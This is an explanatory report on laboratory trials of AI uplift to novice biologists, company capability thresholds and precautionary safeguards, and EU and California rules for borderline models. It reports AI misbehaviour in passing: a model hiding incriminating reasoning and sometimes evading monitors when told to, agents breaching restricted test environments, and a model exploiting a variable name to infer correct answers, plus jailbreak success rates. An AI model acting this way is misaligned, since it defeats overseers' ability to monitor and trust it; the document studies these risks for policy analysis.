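Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, and five in the internet group did. The risk ratio (the first group's rate divided by the second's) is 0.79, so on the face of it AI made success about a fifth less likely. But the result depends on so few people that small changes would reverse it:

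| Completions with AI (of 77) | Completions with internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (actual) | 5 (actual) | 0.79 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.97 |

If two more people had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, the success rate with AI would have been about twice the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

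A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had expected AI to raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting that increase. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and the completion rate in the internet group was only 6.6%. They calculate that at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a completion rate of about 12%. To detect an effect of that size 80% of the time, a trial would need more than 300 people per group.

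The threshold for statistical significance was also high. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13, or 17%, for a significant difference on the test Hong and colleagues used.

The trial still rules out a large absolute gain. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, and even that upper end is far below the 21.6 points in the original plan. But the trial does not exclude a rough doubling of the success rate, which the plan also implied. When success is rare, a doubling can matter even though most people still fail.

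### Results on single tasks

More people completed the individual tasks, so these results say more about smaller effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
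| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because AI may have affected who kept attending, and because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes. With four tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 20%.

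Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who never starts a task also fails all its later steps. Their statistical model, which accounted for this, gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

After seeing that few people had finished and that the main result was uninformative, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in another model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper end of the interval matches that of the main result by coincidence. The estimate of 1.4 is the best single one from the trial, but it is weaker evidence than a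 planned analysis would have given.

The gain per task can't simply be multiplied across the core sequence. Three gains of 1.4 would make success 2.7 times as likely, but the same model's estimate for the whole sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The same people also tended to succeed at more than one core task. If success at each task had been independent, only one or two people in each group would have completed all three.

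A few able novices therefore account for the main result. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes for a detailed analysis. People who scored higher on a reasoning test did better at it, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped them more than it helped lower scorers.

### Expert answers and novice results

The models in the trial had done very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher who helped run the trial and described it for METR (2026).

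Those questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with AI, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. The novices may have used older models, which could explain some of the gap between the last two scores. Still, the results suggest that much of a model's ability can be lost when a beginner uses it, even for tasks that involve no laboratory work.

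*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate across eight sets of written tasks as those with only the internet. This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because a novice in a laboratory has to do several things that a written test leaves out.

A novice has to ask a model a useful question. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details matter. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

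People who used AI more were not clearly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that more use brings more success, but the interval around the estimate is too wide to rule out a considerable benefit.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because laboratory work also takes practical skill and a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

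Finally, a beginner may not notice when a model is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test, published a closer study of those mistakes, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with choices that people can make on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and used those. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

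The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it shows that bad advice, not only a lack of practical skill, could explain much of the failure. This explanation also fits the slightly better result of the internet group, which had no AI advice to mislead it.

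*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a study in which agents planned experiments, operated a powerful microscope and analysed the results themselves. Their knowledge of the field, measured by written questions, did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory, so users' inexperience is not the whole explanation either.

### Newer models

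The trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. By late 2026, all were well behind the best models.

Rodriguez and colleagues, who carried out the RAND and SecureBio analysis, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes the team found and handle poorly written requests better. Both changes should help beginners most, since they are least able to correct a model or phrase a good question. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result, and better advice from a model may only move the difficulty to the hands-on work.

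Tests of newer models also show weaknesses. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. GPT-6 Astra's choices met 40.8% of the marking criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5's met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so an experienced user might get much more out of them than a beginner. The benchmark is small and comes from Gamow Labs, a company that works in this field.

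OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. Its premise is that older tests use charts selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguous images and failed experiments of ordinary laboratory work. Using raw data makes the test more realistic, but it still evaluates the model alone, so it doesn't measure what a beginner could do with the model's help.

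### How far the result reassures

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the novices would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

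Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations.

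The researcher writing for METR also found the result somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. That is a fair reading for untrained people using the models of the time, since the trial would probably have detected a large effect. Participants also had a well-equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and their separate, simplified tasks were easier than a complete project.

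In other respects, an attacker might do better than the participants, who could not study or use AI for the tasks outside their sessions, ask other people for help, or continue after eight weeks. A determined group could practise for months, learn to use the models well, or include someone with laboratory training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also provides almost no information about how much AI would help trained biologists, who need less help with practical skills and are better at spotting wrong answers. Trials with experts would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

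More trials with novices would be easier to arrange. This one cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of written biology questions. But the trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. The METR note proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quick written tests of each new model. If a trial found substantial uplift, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released.

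That would not work for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall once people have downloaded them. It would also leave a gap of several months for other models, so the note advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

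## Safety measures adopted when a dangerous capability could not be ruled out

Companies release leading models every few months, but a laboratory trial of how much AI helps people takes a year or more. Companies therefore have to choose a model's safeguards before anyone knows how much it would help an attacker. At least four times since 2025, Anthropic or OpenAI has treated a model as dangerous because the company's tests could not rule out that it was.

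### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A company safety framework is a published policy that commits the company to certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. The safeguards must be in place before the company releases the model or, at the highest thresholds, before it develops the model further. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had one by mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Under these frameworks, a company first decides whether the model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If so, it decides whether those safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further.

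OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm from AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process.

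These are capability thresholds. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

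The same dangerous capability can pose different levels of risk depending on who has access to the model. The risk may be small if a company offers the model only to fifty vetted researchers, but large if anyone can download it.

Risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities become the thresholds the company uses from day to day. Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more later, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues think regulators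 would have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

None of the thresholds in the four decisions states an acceptable probability of harm:

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it can | First model treated this way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
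| OpenAI's High in biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
| OpenAI's High in cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Critical in cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

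"Significantly", "meaningful" and "many" have no numbers attached, so someone has to decide which test result counts. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests that an evaluator fix a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and define the model's capability level as the hardest level of task at which it still reaches that rate. On the curve from educational testing with a steepness of 1, a model succeeds 10% of the time at tasks about 2.2 units harder than those it completes half the time. Using 10% instead of 50% therefore raises the same model's capability level by about 2.2 units, which could put it over a threshold.

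### Two decisions about biology

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The second condition puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming the model is safe.

Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 could really help a beginner build a weapon, so it released the model to the public under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including tasks on acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The report also notes that models take longer to assess as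 they get closer to a capability threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers as they are written and block those that would help with a weapon. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Making a weapon takes a long series of difficult steps, and a universal jailbreak could give an attacker help with every one, whereas a single forbidden answer would be of little use. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, planned to fix new ones within days or weeks, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also applies to three other kinds.

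ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief with the weights could run the model without any classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. The weights are so large that copying them at that speed would take a long time, which gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing the theft.

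Later evidence did not settle whether Opus 4 needed all of these safety measures. The laboratory trial with novices included Opus 4, but the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled the novices' success rate.

Two months after the Opus 4 decision, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse websites and use a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching this level. The agent's ability to use websites mattered because OpenAI's biology tests measure whether a model can use tools, for instance to order materials online, as well as whether it gives useful information. In the agent's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that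 the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It released the agent to paying subscribers with training to refuse dangerous requests, always-on classifiers, and a process for banning users who misused it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are similar, but OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. This fixed baseline guards against what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If a company compared each model with the best AI already available, every release could add a little risk and still look harmless. But a fixed baseline may also lead a company to hold back a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already get elsewhere.

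### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI had been preparing for a model with High cybersecurity capability since at least December 2025. *Strengthening cyber resilience* said the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Scores on capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability. It again said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Its tests included capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws for the model to exploit. Both have since become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and both use prepared targets rather than a company's protected systems. OpenAI released the model to paying users with automated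 monitoring and a programme that gave vetted security professionals fuller access. Outside developers had to wait longer to build it into their own products.

OpenAI's description of High had also changed and was now close to the framework's definition of Critical. In its December post, OpenAI described High as including models that can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. Critical differs only in requiring a model to do this in "many" hardened systems and without human help, which are the hardest conditions to test.

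Six months later, OpenAI faced the same problem at the next level up, Critical. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. It tightened security around the model, started monitoring all its work as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standards. Astra remained a precautionary case until 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it did meet the threshold.

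The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Other tests gave these results:

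| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's "Elite" challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI's own experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised the work but were not allowed to give Astra ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer itself. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

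However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It may have defined "hardened" differently from OpenAI or given Astra fewer resources, since OpenAI allowed the model up to 64 helper agents. Public evidence shows that Astra can break into some hardened systems without human guidance, but it is a matter of judgement whether this amounts to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, and overestimating the capability is safer than underestimating it, but even the final designation is partly precautionary.

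OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems monitor what Astra does, and they can also stop legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the affected tasks may be unrelated to security.

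Some of the monitoring depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was better behaved than Sol in most tests, so this may rarely matter in practice, but it makes good behaviour harder to verify.

### How likely the danger has to be

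A simple decision rule shows when a precaution is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, and L the expected harm if it does and the company releases it without extra safeguards. Let r be the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The safeguards then prevent an expected harm of q × r × L, so the company should adopt them when:

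q × r × L > C, or equivalently q > C / (r × L)

Suppose that the safeguards cost 1 unit, the expected harm is 50 units and the safeguards would prevent 80% of it. The company should act if q is above 1 / (0.8 × 50), or 2.5%. It should act even though the model is probably harmless, much as a homeowner insures a house that will probably never burn down. The required probability varies with the other numbers:

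| Share of harm prevented (r) | Harm (L) | Cost (C) | Act if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 500 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 20% | 50 | 1 | 10% |
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 25% |

L has to include the chance that anyone uses the capability to cause harm. A disaster that would cause 50,000 units of harm and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening gives an L of 50. Leaving out that chance would make almost any safeguard look worthwhile.

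These measures also have substantial drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Users lose time to false alarms, and security teams that can't get full access may fix flaws more slowly.

The value of r is easy to overestimate because an attacker can try again after a refusal. If 8.5% of jailbreak attempts got past Astra's refusals and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's other defences may stop the attacker, so r could still be high, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show this.

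"Cannot rule out" supplies no value for q. It means only that q is above zero, which is true of almost any capability in almost any model. Suppose a model with the capability would fail a particular test 30% of the time, and a model without it would always fail. If the model fails, q depends on how likely the capability seemed beforehand:

| Probability before the test | Probability after the model fails it |
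|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 23% |

In all three cases, the company could truthfully say that it cannot rule out the capability. With a cut-off of 2.5%, it should add safeguards only in the second and third cases.

A company could instead give a rough range for q, such as 5% to 20%, and explain what evidence would change it. The range would be partly guesswork, and the company might fear that critics would treat it as a precise measurement. But the company already relies on such a guess when it decides to act, and publishing the range would let outsiders challenge it.

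The rule also covers only when to add safeguards, and a company needs a different calculation to decide whether to release the model. Once OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, q was close to 1. With the invented figures above, safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm would cost 1 unit and leave 10 units of expected harm, so release would make sense only if it brought more than 11 units of benefit. In public, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not estimate how much risk remained.

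### Whether the thresholds still mean anything

OpenAI treats every test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Critics can reply that such a test can never rule out a dangerous capability. If "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger safeguards, every model should trigger them, and the threshold would not distinguish between models.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but with only the ordinary ASL-2 protections, because it had improved much less on the weapons-related tests. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity but not Critical. The companies therefore appear to use "cannot rule out" to mean that they can't rule a capability out with reasonable confidence, although they don't say how much confidence they require.

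Astra's biology results show how much depends on that. OpenAI used four tests for the Critical level in biology, three of them new. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose as a sign that a model may have reached the capability. Astra scored below all four:

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells would assemble | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
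| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

(The fourth test, on how bacterial viruses evolve, uses a scale on which lower scores are better. Astra's best score was 12.58 and the threshold was 9.40.)

OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and admits they are difficult to set. For the three new tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test in which some versions of the model had used a variable's name to work out how many answers were correct. With thresholds this uncertain, OpenAI could have said it couldn't rule out the Critical level in biology either.

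Still, treating the two fields differently was justified. In cybersecurity, Astra had produced working attacks and far outperformed its predecessor. In biology, it had barely improved on two of the three tests in the table. When a threshold is uncertain, a model that falls short of it and isn't getting closer is less concerning than one that is approaching it rapidly.

### Who decides when to be cautious

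A more serious criticism is that companies choose when to be cautious. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Another post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticizes the removal of the Low and Medium levels, which had helped outsiders see how close a model was to danger. In November 2026, Business Standard reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies.

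OpenAI's handling of Astra supports the critics in one respect. The company may well have met its own standard for Critical models, but it was writing that standard in the same weeks as it was applying it. Its framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain that standard, because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, it paused the work that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest. On 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions.

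OpenAI and Anthropic have made their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around published risk reports and plans for improving safety. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

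There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions, since a careful company that stops may achieve little if careless ones carry on. But if every company reasons this way, each exception can trigger the next, and the thresholds offer the least protection when competition is strongest. At the time of the Opus 4 decision, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. Laws in California and the European Union now impose some binding rules.

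Defenders of precautionary designation have a strong case on timing. If the possible harm is thousands of deaths, waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. The tests are weak, and the best evidence of how much a model helps novices arrives long after the model is on sale. Anthropic also wanted to start early so that it could fix the faults it expected in the first version of its safeguards before they mattered.

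These are good reasons to add safeguards before the evidence is complete, but much weaker reasons to release the model. In all four decisions, the company acknowledged that the model might be dangerous and released it anyway, so the public's safety depended on whether the safeguards worked. The companies have published much more about what the models can do than about how much harm the safeguards would prevent.

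### Decisions since October 2026

In 2026, agents under test repeatedly reached systems outside their test environments, and companies responded with stricter rules for training, internal use and release. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The company now monitors all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as Astra.

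Later that month, less than two months after the first Critical designation, OpenAI released a second Critical model in an ordinary product launch. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Terra as a cheap model for high-volume work such as entering invoices into accounting software. It costs $1 per million input tokens, and OpenAI made it available to most paying users and to outside developers with the protections it had built for Astra.

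Some of this was predictable, because abilities get cheaper and a company can reuse safeguards that work. But a lower price also lets attackers afford more attempts, and if more people use the model, more of them may try to get around its safeguards. Safeguards that were adequate for Astra may therefore be inadequate for Terra, even if the models are equally capable.

OpenAI has held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

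By November, reaching a capability threshold no longer determined whether OpenAI released a model. OpenAI sold Terra even though it was Critical, and kept GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company until it had better evidence that Astra was safe. Safety cases suit this situation better than a finding of "cannot rule out", because they require the company to show why the remaining risk is acceptable. They will be much more convincing if outsiders can read and reject them. For now, the reviewers OpenAI names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

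## How the EU code of practice and California law treat borderline models

The European Union and California now have binding rules on how companies decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Both let developers choose the level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. The rules mainly cover how developers test their models, what they report and whether they follow their own policies.

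In a hypothetical borderline case, a company with annual revenue of $1 billion trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In one of 20 test runs, the model takes over the control systems of a simulated electricity company without human help. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a success rate of 10%. Because it measured 5%, the developer believes the model is just below the threshold and wants to release it.

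One success in twenty runs is too little evidence that a model's success rate is below 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%, and a company would need about 140 runs at the same success rate to bring the upper end down to 10%. The result also depends on how the policy counts attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts, so it would exceed a 10% threshold for pass@5.

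### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the invented model's training took 20 times that number.

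A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The company can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

It is less clear when the duties begin. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as those essential to a service the company sells. A powerful model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore fall outside the Act. The invented model is about to go on sale, so the Act covers it.

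Most companies with such models comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its obligations, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

### What the Code requires after one success in 20

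Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin has to allow for the chance that the model will improve after the test, that the test missed some of its ability, or that attackers will get around the safeguards. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". A cautious company could use the upper end of the confidence interval, 25%, which would put the invented model over the threshold. A less cautious one could argue that 5% is already half the threshold. But it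 would have to justify that choice in detail to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and 20 runs would be weak evidence.

A signatory might have to act even if its model is below the threshold, because the code also requires action when the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. On AISI's simulated company network, the best model went from no completions in ten attempts to three within about two months, so a model at half the threshold could plausibly cross it after an ordinary update. The company would then have to add safeguards, restrict or postpone the release as necessary, and reassess the risk.

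All this assumes that the company found the success. With only ten runs, it would have had about a 60% chance of seeing none. The Code sets no minimum number of runs, but it requires "high scientific and technical rigour" and gives large enough samples and measures of statistical power as examples. It also requires elicitation that reduces the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. At a minimum, the tests have to match what attackers in the company's risk scenarios could do and the tools that ordinary users are likely to have.

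Under the Code, evaluators should have a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Code sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while some outside testers now get only a few days before a release.

The type of attacker a company assumes can matter more than any of these requirements. The Code's glossary describes a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This definition applies to protecting a model's weights from theft, and the Code has no equivalent for test budgets, so a company whose scenarios assume a lone amateur could spend much less on testing than one that expects a criminal gang.

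Companies' practices also vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their published methods with the Code, citing examples such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in weapons tests.

### What the AI Office and outsiders would see

The company has to include the result in a Model Report for the AI Office, along with all other test results relevant to the risk and a description of the elicitation. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five runs chosen at random from the 20 would have only a one-in-four chance of including the successful one. But the company also has to supply any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, which surely includes the only successful attack.

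The AI Office normally receives this report by the release date, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. That summary could state that the model was below the relevant tier without mentioning the one success.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a company that started looking for a qualified evaluator early but couldn't find one. The second is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, if the company has assessed the earlier model's risks or that model was on sale before the Code appeared. To use the second exception, the company must show that the new model does no better on light-weight benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This could exempt a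 jagged model, because a light-weight benchmark may easily miss an attack that succeeds once in 20 long runs. A company that knew about the success could hardly claim the exception unless the earlier model could do the same.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

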